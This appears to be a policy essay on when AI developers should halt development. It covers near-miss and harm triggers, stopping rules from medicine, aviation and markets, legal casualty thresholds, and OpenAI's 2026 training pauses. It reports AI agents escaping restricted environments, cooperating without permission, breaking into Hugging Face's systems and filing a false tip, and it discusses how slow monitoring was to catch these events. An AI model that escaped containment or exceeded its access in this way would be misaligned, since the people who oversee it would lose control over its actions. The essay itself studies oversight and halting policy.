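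No harm trigger would have fired, since no detective acted on the tip. A capability trigger would not have fired either, because the ability to fill in web forms is ordinary and useful. Whether the incident counts as a near miss depends on the definition. With a weaker spam filter, the tip could have wasted investigators' time or pointed them towards an innocent person, which would have been a real harm but nowhere near a catastrophe. Anthropic said that this and the other cases in its report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins, which is fair for a single false tip. The delay in noticing it is more worrying, because the same monitoring might have taken just as long to detect something worse.

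People can also see a near miss without recognising it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A near-miss trigger therefore needs someone whose job is to investigate odd events, and a deadline for doing so.

Anthropic's response to the Philadelphia case was a small conditional halt. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The halt's scope matches the fault, and it has a condition for resuming, although Anthropic decides when that condition is met. Staff are more likely to report a near miss if they expect a narrow halt like this one than if they expect the whole company to close.

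A commitment could also make slow detection a trigger. For example, a developer might promise to suspend any activity in which an incident went unnoticed for more than 30 days, until it had repaired the monitoring. This would give the developer a reason to look for incidents. Leniency for self-reporting could complement such a rule. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

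### Have the triggers of 2020 already been met?

Developers can also choose triggers that turn out to be wrong. Besides deceptive or misaligned behaviour, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists two other triggers that a cautious person might have chosen in 2020. One is AI that breaks out of containment in a simplified experiment. The other is AI with some agentic ability, meaning it can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

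The post argues that, since models have met or nearly met all three conditions, people should act as though they had made the promise. Otherwise they may accept a danger simply because it arrived gradually. The post dismisses quibbles over whether models have fully met each condition, arguing that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous rather than wait until it definitely is. Development would resume once safety researchers agreed on the necessary protections and developers had put them in place.

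The usual reply is that some of these triggers were badly chosen. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" now describes ordinary commercial products that write software and book travel. In 2020 agentic ability may have seemed a good proxy for danger, because nobody had seen an agent that was useful and mostly controllable. A break-out in a toy example shows that a model can get around restrictions researchers built for the test, but it is little evidence of whether the model could defeat real security. A halt on either condition would have kept researchers from studying more capable models, while preventing little or no catastrophic harm.

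This reply is convincing about agentic ability. It is weaker about containment, because the events of 2026 also meet a stricter version of that trigger. Someone who found toy examples unpersuasive could have written "an AI agent gets past its restrictions and enters another company's live systems, with nobody directing the individual steps". Agents at OpenAI did this between May and July. The Claude break-ins are more ambiguous, because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The reply is more convincing about deception than about containment, but less so than about agentic ability. As worded, the deception trigger would cover experiments designed to provoke deception as well as deception in ordinary use, which is much stronger evidence of danger.

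The proposed condition for resuming is a more serious flaw. Safety researchers disagree about how large the risks are, so a pause that lasts until they agree on the remedy might never end. Karnofsky (2026) warns more generally about commitments made far in advance. A rigid promise makes it harder for a developer to do the wrong thing later if the developer predicted the future correctly, but otherwise it can divert staff from more useful safety work or provoke a backlash against safety rules in general.

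Still, a developer that did not want to stop would also say it had chosen the wrong trigger. This excuse is hardest to tell from an honest correction when a model is about to cross the threshold, as when Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research in February 2026. A developer could make its corrections more credible by recording why it chose each trigger and by reviewing its triggers on fixed dates while its models are still well short of them.

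### Stopping rules in medicine, aviation, robotaxis and markets

Other industries have had to decide in advance, or in a hurry, when to stop something valuable.

| Case | Who decided | Trigger | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's Health Initiative hormone trial, 2002 | The US government institute that sponsored it, on the advice of an independent monitoring board | Breast cancers crossed a boundary set in advance, and overall harms exceeded benefits | Nothing; participants stopped the treatment for good |
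| AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trials, 2020 | The company paused; independent reviewers and regulators examined the case | One participant's unexplained serious illness | Regulators' approval, after six days in Britain and nearly seven weeks in the United States |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | National aviation regulators, starting with China's | A second fatal crash that resembled the first | Approval of redesigned software and new pilot training, after 20 months in the United States |
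| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles; the company then stopped elsewhere | A serious injury, and the department's finding that Cruise had misrepresented safety information | The department's satisfaction, which Cruise never obtained for driverless cars |
| US stock-market circuit breakers | An automatic rule of the exchanges | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes for the first two levels; the next trading day for the third |

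Clinical trials have the most developed rules for stopping early, because researchers who look at their data repeatedly will eventually see a false alarm. If they test five times during a trial, each time accepting a 5% chance of error, the chance of wrongly finding an effect rises to about 14%. Statisticians therefore set interim boundaries, which specify how strong the evidence must be at each look. Under one common design, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, researchers can justify stopping at the first of five looks only if a result that extreme would arise by chance at most about five times in a million. By the last look, the threshold is about 4%, close to the usual 5%. Trials often require weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

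An independent data monitoring board usually applies these boundaries. Unlike the researchers running the trial, its members see which patients received the treatment, and they can weigh evidence that the formula leaves out. In the hormone trial of 16,608 women, the board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. AI developers have no close equivalent, because the people who read the incident logs generally work for the company that would have to stop.

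The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator measures a danger but has not decided what level requires a halt. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault involved in the crash and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing another 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA followed two days later, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

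After the first crash, the FAA expected its instructions to pilots to contain the problem while Boeing prepared the repair. It had an estimate that could have served as a capability trigger, but no rule required action based on it. The second crash made the pattern hard to dismiss, which the estimate had not done. A rule that grounded every aircraft type after one crash would have prevented the second disaster, but it would also ground many types after accidents caused by weather, maintenance or pilots.

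In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its active fleet. On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for cars without a safety driver, saying partly that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The case suggests that companies have less reason to conceal an incident when an outside authority can punish concealment more severely than the incident itself. Without such an authority, a shutdown commitment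 triggered by harm mostly gives developers a reason to hide the harm.

Stock market circuit breakers come closest to a pure rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that exchanges set the rule in calm conditions so that nobody has to decide in a panic. US exchanges used it four times in March 2020. The rule works because the index is public, changes by the second and leaves the firms whose trading stops nothing to reinterpret. The level that triggers a halt still matters. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Many investors appear to have hurried to sell before the halt, pushing prices down further. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. An AI developer approaching a capability threshold might similarly hurry to finish a training run or release a model before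 the halt takes effect.

A less disruptive halt needs less evidence to justify it. A vaccine trial can pause for one unexplained illness because the pause may last only days. Grounding an entire fleet is far more disruptive, and regulators waited for much more evidence before doing it. A developer could likewise promise a short, narrow halt after one near miss and a longer or broader one after several.

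### How many incidents should it take?

An example with invented figures can help compare stopping after one incident with stopping after several. Suppose a developer averages two serious incidents a year when its safeguards work and eight when they have failed. Suppose also that incidents follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a constant average rate. In six months, the developer should expect one incident if the safeguards work and four if they have failed.

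If the expected number of incidents is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* incidents is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>*m*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. With working safeguards, the probabilities of zero, one and two incidents are 36.8%, 36.8% and 18.4%. They add up to 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of three or more. With failed safeguards, the same three probabilities add up to 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of three or more. The same method gives the results for other rules.

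| Halt when a six-month period has at least | Chance of a false alarm if safeguards work | Chance of catching the failure if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| One incident | 63% | 98% |
| Two incidents | 26% | 91% |
| Three incidents | 8% | 76% |
| Four incidents | 2% | 57% |

Halting after one incident instead of three raises the share of failures caught by 22 percentage points, but it also raises the false alarm rate by 55 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely failure was beforehand and how much more harm a missed failure does than a needless halt. If the safeguards have a 10% chance of having failed, the stricter rule is better only when a missed failure does at least 23 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the chance is 50%, the threshold falls to 2.5 times. A two-week suspension of internet access does little harm compared with a serious break-in, so one incident may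 be enough to justify it. Stopping all of a company's models is much more disruptive, and for minor incidents it would be reasonable to wait for three.

The percentages do not show how much damage occurs before the halt. Once the safeguards have failed, the first incident comes after a month and a half on average, and the third after four and a half months. Halting after the third incident instead of the first therefore means two more incidents. If any one incident could be irreversible, halting after the first is already too late, and the developer also needs a capability trigger.

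False alarms also affect whether people will keep accepting the rule. Again assuming a 10% chance of failure, about half the halts under "halt at three" would be justified, compared with 15% under "halt at one". At 15%, employees and customers would soon expect each halt to be needless. Keeping the first halt short, and extending it only if investigators find a real fault, would make false alarms easier to tolerate.

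These figures assume that the developer finds every incident. If it finds only half, "halt at three" catches failed safeguards 32% of the time instead of 76%, while "halt at one" still catches them 86% of the time. Delay also matters, because at eight incidents a year, between one and two more incidents would occur in the 72 days that Anthropic took to discover the Philadelphia tip. Rules that wait for several incidents therefore need better monitoring, and preferably an outsider who can search the logs.

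A raw count of incidents can also mislead because it rises with use. If customers use a model four times as much and the safeguards remain equally good, two incidents a year become eight, which could trigger the halt just because the model is popular. Aviation regulators avoid this by comparing accidents with the number of flights or hours flown, and AI developers could count incidents per million tasks. One flaw can also cause incidents in many agents in the same week. Counting separate causes would prevent a single flaw from triggering the halt by itself, but someone would have to decide which incidents share a cause, and that should not be the developer alone.

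## How much harm should it take to trigger a halt?

The case for a halt depends on how likely the harm is and how much would be lost by halting, as well as on the size of the harm, so no single casualty figure can settle the question. The best-known figure is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and comes from California, where it determines which dangers developers must plan for. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill in which Anthropic had used the same figure to limit when the government could stop a model.

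### What the figures in law set off

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. The act gives no official the power to block a model, however large the risk.

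Its reporting duties start at a much lower level of harm. If a developer loses control of a model and one person dies or is injured, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury to anyone, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act shows that a harm threshold and its legal consequence can change separately. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of that much harm. Amendments then lowered the threshold to California's and removed the prohibition. When the act takes effect in January 2027, it will require large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72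 hours.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, doesn't set a number of casualties that would trigger a halt. Developers that sign it define their own tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also agree to report serious incidents, and a single death is enough to require a report.

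| Rule | Level of harm | Must the harm have happened? | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No | A duty to plan |
| SB 53, loss of control | One death or injury | Yes | A report within 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent danger | A risk of death or serious injury to anyone | No, but an incident must have | A warning within 24 hours |
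| RAISE Act as amended, catastrophic risk | Same as California's | No | A duty to plan |
| EU code, serious incident | One death | Yes | A report within 10 days |
| EU code, risk acceptance | No figure; the developer sets the level | No | A duty on the developer not to proceed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, but the risk must be imminent | A power to ask a court to block the model |

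A high harm threshold matters little in a duty to plan, since a developer that plans for the deaths of 50 people will usually have thought about the deaths of ten. It matters more in a power to stop, because nobody can use that power when the harm falls below the threshold.

Because both states' definitions require a "single incident", a model that helped 200 criminals kill one person each would not pose a catastrophic risk under either, although it would have contributed to four times as many deaths as the threshold requires. The thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage are fairly consistent with each other. Together they imply a value of $20 million per death, and the US Department of Transportation has in recent years valued preventing one death at about $13 million.

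### The bill that Anthropic drafted

In June 2026 Anthropic published policy proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the confidential text and published it on 16 October.

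According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk were foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would also have to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

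The draft's definition, as quoted by Novara Media, requires more than 50 victims and counts serious injuries equally with deaths, although several headlines described it as a test of 50 deaths. A risk of 51 crippling injuries would therefore qualify, but a risk of exactly 50 deaths would not. The government could act before anyone has died, so the test relies on a forecast of harm rather than harm that has already occurred. If the press reports describe the permitted sources of risk fully, they are narrower than California's because they leave out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also omit automated research, which the draft addresses in other ways.

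Most of the information would come from independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. A developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that the 72 hours would start when the assessment ended, and that Commerce would then take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. No other federal department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

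Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said, and that the judge would decide every question afresh, without deferring to the department. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

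The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting at frontier developers. These laws include SB 53, from which the draft takes its figures, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. States could keep their laws on child safety and civil rights. But Hashim notes that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

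### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim thinks Anthropic's version has better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. But he considers it much weaker, because it sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and makes it very hard to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

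Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued that it would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than it is today. He also objected that it required the judge to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it available. The second complaint is a little overstated, because Commerce's petition would be about the harm of leaving the model available, and a judge could hardly ignore that. But a developer's lawyers could cite the statute when they asked the court to give weight to lost revenue, while the government's lawyers would have no equivalent clause.

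Another criticism was that the draft would be hard to update. It would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could correct a badly chosen threshold. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement with a rebuttal. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law, that they would not absolve companies of liability, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. On blocking, he said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace or chemical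 hazards, but also wanted protection against abuse of a substantial power. He conceded that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to.

Abuse is a plausible concern. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, but he says it has already done this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies. A formal procedure with quick access to a court would protect developers better, and it would not need to put the whole burden of proof on the government before a halt.

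Cimino's comparison with workplace safety also undercuts the draft's threshold of 51 people. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the US labour secretary can ask a federal court to restrain an imminent danger, and the court can issue a temporary order for up to five days without notifying the employer. The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm, but there is no minimum number of victims, so a danger to one worker in an unsupported trench is enough. If a court can close a trench to protect one person, it is hard to see why a model should have to threaten 51 before it can be blocked. One possible reason is that an employer loses only a few days' work when a trench is closed, whereas blocking a frontier model affects millions of users. But that is an argument for weighing the disruption each order would cause, which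 a fixed threshold does not do.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state law, which Cimino said was "not precise enough". He wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company had said in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as its framework. The leaked draft was hard to reconcile with that position because Commerce could have enforced little of the framework without winning in court.

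In November, Amodei outlined the closest thing to a revised proposal, legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. It goes well beyond the October draft, but it is an early outline that a court could not apply, so the threshold remains open.

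### Does a threshold of 50 permit 49 deaths?

Much of the press coverage treated the threshold as an amount of harm that companies were allowed to cause. TechSpot remarked that causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently wasn't a problem. Critics in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) said the proposal would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, answers that setting a threshold for using the power to block a release does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. Similarly, a 2013 US statute defines a mass killing as three or more killings in a single incident and allows the attorney general to help state police investigate one if they ask, but this does not make it acceptable to murder two people. A developer whose model contributed to 49 deaths would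 still face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, and Cimino said the draft preserved the states' common law on liability.

The reply is legally correct, because the draft would not have made 30 deaths lawful. But it depends on other remedies being available, and lawsuits come only after the deaths. If Commerce expected a model to kill 30 people next month, it could not use the blocking power, no other federal agency could suspend the model, and states could not do so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Cimino said the government would keep its national security powers and export controls, but those serve other purposes and might not fit the case. The draft could therefore have left the government with no reliable way to prevent the deaths.

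That suggests a narrower objection than the one in the headlines. The same figure would be much less troubling in a bill that added a federal emergency power and left existing powers alone. It becomes a problem when the bill removes the alternatives, because the threshold for using one power then applies to nearly all early intervention.

Neely is also concerned about who chose the number, observing that a regulated company tends to choose a standard it can meet. Anthropic, however, took the number from a California law about planning and transparency. Mowshowitz points out that thresholds were always a compromise between industry, which wanted them higher, and people worried about AI, who wanted them lower. He thinks incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, have since strengthened the case for lowering them. But the legislators who agreed on the figure for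 that law might not have accepted it as a condition for stopping a model.

### Why severity is not enough

Suppose one model has a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic within the next year that would kill a million people. Another has a 90% chance of enabling an attack on a power grid next week that would kill 60. The usual way to compare these risks is to multiply probability by severity, which gives the expected number of deaths, meaning the average if the same situation arose many times. This is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 for the pandemic and 0.9 × 60 = 54 for the grid attack, so by this measure the pandemic risk is about 185 times worse.

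Both dangers involve more than 50 deaths, so both meet the casualty threshold, but the imminence requirement may exclude the one with more expected deaths. A judge would probably accept that an attack is imminent if it is likely to happen next week. A pandemic with a 1% chance of occurring at some point in the year is neither close nor likely, so the developer could reasonably argue that it fails the test. If the court agreed, it could block the model with 54 expected deaths but not the one with 10,000.

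A better definition of imminence would compare the time until the harm with the time needed to prevent it by other means. The workplace safety statute does this by covering dangers that could cause harm immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove them. If someone could start making a weapon with a model's help on the day of the model's release, and nobody could take back that help afterwards, the last opportunity to prevent the harm is before the release, even if the attack is months away.

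Engineers have dealt with rare disasters by limiting probability and severity together. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by a line on a graph of the frequency of radioactive releases against their size, with larger releases required to be rarer. Safety engineers now draw similar graphs for deaths, known as F–N curves, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people.

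To draw the curve, analysts list the ways an accident could happen and estimate how often each would occur, typically from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. They estimate the deaths from each, then add up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least ten people, then of those that would kill at least 100, and so on. If the curve rises above the permitted line at any point, the plant needs more protection or should not operate.

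In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 people or more: the risk is intolerable if the expected frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 50 people, but it describes the required likelihood only as "material".

The British limit covers only one point on the graph. One way to extend it is to lower the tolerable frequency in proportion as deaths rise, so that the product of the two stays at 0.01 deaths a year. An accident killing a million people would then be tolerable only at one in 100 million a year. The pandemic above exceeds this extended limit by a factor of a million, and the grid attack by a factor of about 5,400. Both models should therefore be stopped, which seems right.

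Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. A Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites reduces the tolerable frequency a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. It tolerates accidents killing at least ten people no more than once in 100,000 years, and those killing at least 100 no more than once in ten million. The guideline reflects a judgement that one disaster with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each, perhaps because it overwhelms hospitals and destroys communities. Nobody designed either rule for a million deaths, so extending them that far shows only that the limits get stricter as deaths rise.

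### From a tolerable risk to a trigger

AI developers lack the kind of failure-rate data that exists for pumps and valves. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addresses this problem and distinguishes a risk threshold, which is a limit on how much risk is acceptable, from the capability thresholds that developers already use. A risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

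They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds refer directly to the harm people want to avoid, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend setting the tolerable risk first, using it to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those when deciding what to do. If risk estimates become more reliable, they can play a more direct part. They also argue that regulators, not companies, are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear. The October draft did not give Commerce that role.

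An example with invented numbers shows how the conversion works. Suppose regulators will tolerate at most a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model helps cause a pandemic. Suppose also that 20 groups a year would try to misuse it, that the developer's filters fail to stop one group in 100, and that a group which gets past them succeeds with probability *s*. The yearly risk is roughly 20 × 0.01 × *s*, so the capability threshold is *s* = 0.05%, the highest value that keeps the risk within the limit.

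At 10%, the bottom of the range Karnofsky suggested for his tripwire, the same assumptions give a yearly risk of 2%, or 200 times the limit. To keep a model that capable within the limit, the filters would have to stop all but one in 20,000 groups. A capability threshold that ignores the safeguards will therefore be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer first state the risk it will tolerate as a probability and a severity, then translate that tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions. In each pair, if an indicator of danger reaches one level, the protections must reach a corresponding level. These pairs resemble if-then commitments, except that outsiders can see the tolerance behind them and argue that it is too high.

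The weakness of this calculation is that its intermediate values are guesses. If the number of groups is 200 instead of 20, the threshold for *s* falls to 0.005%, a chance too small for any test of a model to detect. But stating the assumptions at least makes clear what people disagree about, which a figure of 50 deaths alone does not.

### Weighing the risk against the delay

A tolerance still does not say whether a particular halt is worth its cost. The simplest rule is to halt if the harm it prevents is worth more than the delay. In symbols, halt if

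*p* × *r* × *N* × *v* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the disaster without a halt, *r* is the share of that risk the halt removes, *N* is the number of deaths, *v* is the value placed on preventing one death, and *C* is the cost of the halt. Dividing the cost by the other terms gives the break-even probability, above which halting is worthwhile. The table uses $13 million for *v* and assumes that the halt removes all the risk. The costs are invented.

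| Halt and its cost | Break-even probability for 60 deaths | Break-even probability for a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week suspension of one feature, $20 million | 2.6% | 1 in 650,000 |
| Six-week delay to a release, $2 billion | Never worthwhile | 1 in 6,500 |
| Six-month halt to all of a company's models, $50 billion | Never worthwhile | 1 in 260 |

The rule would not justify a six-week delay even if the 60 deaths were certain. Many people would reject that result, and the law usually does too, since a company may not knowingly kill 60 strangers because stopping would cost it $2 billion. The formula treats everyone's gains and losses as interchangeable, although the developer collects the revenue and other people die. It works better for uncertain risks spread over a whole population, which are the kind governments developed the $13 million figure for.

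If experts put the risk of a million deaths at 1%, they would have to be overestimating it 65-fold before a six-week delay stopped being worthwhile. Precise forecasts are therefore less necessary when the harm is enormous and the halt is short.

The share of risk removed, *r*, is a bigger problem. With a 1% risk of a million deaths, a six-month halt that removed all the danger would be worth $130 billion and cost $50 billion. If a rival released a similar model a few weeks later, the halt might remove only a tenth of the danger, and its value would fall to $13 billion. Its value would also fall if the developer did nothing useful with the six months, because the danger would remain when work resumed. Neither the California figure nor Anthropic's draft test measures how much of the danger a halt would remove.

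The cost of a halt is also easy to exaggerate, because the developer knows most about it and has an incentive to quote a high number. Customers who cannot use one model will often pay for a rival's, so society loses much less than the developer does. However, a long halt may delay medical research or other benefits that never appear in the developer's accounts. Valuing each death at $13 million probably understates the harm from a catastrophe large enough to disrupt food supplies or government, which would harm many more people than it killed directly.

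These uncertainties matter least for brief halts, so a law could let a court suspend a model for several days on fairly slight evidence and require stronger evidence for each extension. Commerce would not have to prove before the suspension that 51 people were about to be hurt. The developer would lose days of operation but get its hearing while the model was off, and the evaluators would have time to find out whether *p* was closer to 1% or to one in a million.

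## What happened when OpenAI paused training after incidents in 2026?

OpenAI halted part of its frontier work twice between July and October 2026, each time after models under test got out of a restricted environment. The first pause in training lasted two weeks and the second at most eleven days. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop its most advanced work and start it again. They are weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long or damaging halt, because OpenAI set the terms of both.

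### From the first signs to the attack on Hugging Face

Between May and July, OpenAI's agents repeatedly got past the restrictions on their training and testing, cooperated without permission, and finally broke into Hugging Face and other outside services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity before the end of May.

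The warning did not reach the managers who handled the response when the agents caused an outage on 4 July, and they did not understand what the other team had seen. Security staff fixed the faults they could find, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents had escaped again by 8 July, the day OpenAI completed the repairs, and over the next four days they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. In effect, OpenAI had stopped, made repairs and restarted within a week, without first finding out what the agents had been doing.

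Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators linked it to the break-in the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

### The first pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained on 18 August that the company had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters, the computers its researchers use for experiments, wherever a model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven the attack, which it had never meant to release. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly.

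OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its August accounts give no dates for the pause, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) places the start in late July. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them as an intruder would, and extend the monitoring to more of the company's work.

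OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and consultation with experts. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A significant number of these tasks were still paused on 18 August, and the company was moving safety work to the new environments first.

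On 26 August, the largest reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had planned had not started and was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved. The October news articles reporting that frontier training had resumed, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, do not mention whether this run had gone ahead.

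OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the finding. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. On 7 August the company had promised safeguards suited to a model of this ability, and tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations. It had not said what test results would be good enough for release.

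### Which halts OpenAI had promised in advance

OpenAI had promised only the halt to Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release it. A model reaches that level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

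In one respect, OpenAI was stricter than the wording of its framework. The trigger is a model reaching the threshold, but OpenAI acted when early results could not rule this out. It treated uncertainty as a reason to stop, much as Karnofsky recommends with his buffer. However, Fortune understood the framework as a commitment to pause the model's development, and OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. The framework allows the rest to continue if the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

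Under the framework, the decision was up to OpenAI's leadership, and regulators had no vote. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

The Hugging Face attack did not meet any trigger in the framework. The model mainly responsible was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical. OpenAI therefore decided on the halt in its research clusters after the event. The same is probably true of the two-week training pause, since by Kahn's dating it began before the Astra finding. But OpenAI gives both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

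OpenAI halted some work on one model because of a capability trigger written in advance. Its broader halt was a response to harm it had made no promise about. A developer that relies on capability triggers alone may therefore have no rule for its most serious incident.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. The company had a good reason, because its safeguards had not covered all the internal tests in which models could do damage. But a rewrite also lets OpenAI weaken the clause that had just required it to stop, just as Anthropic weakened its threshold for automated research in February.

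### The 30-minute rule

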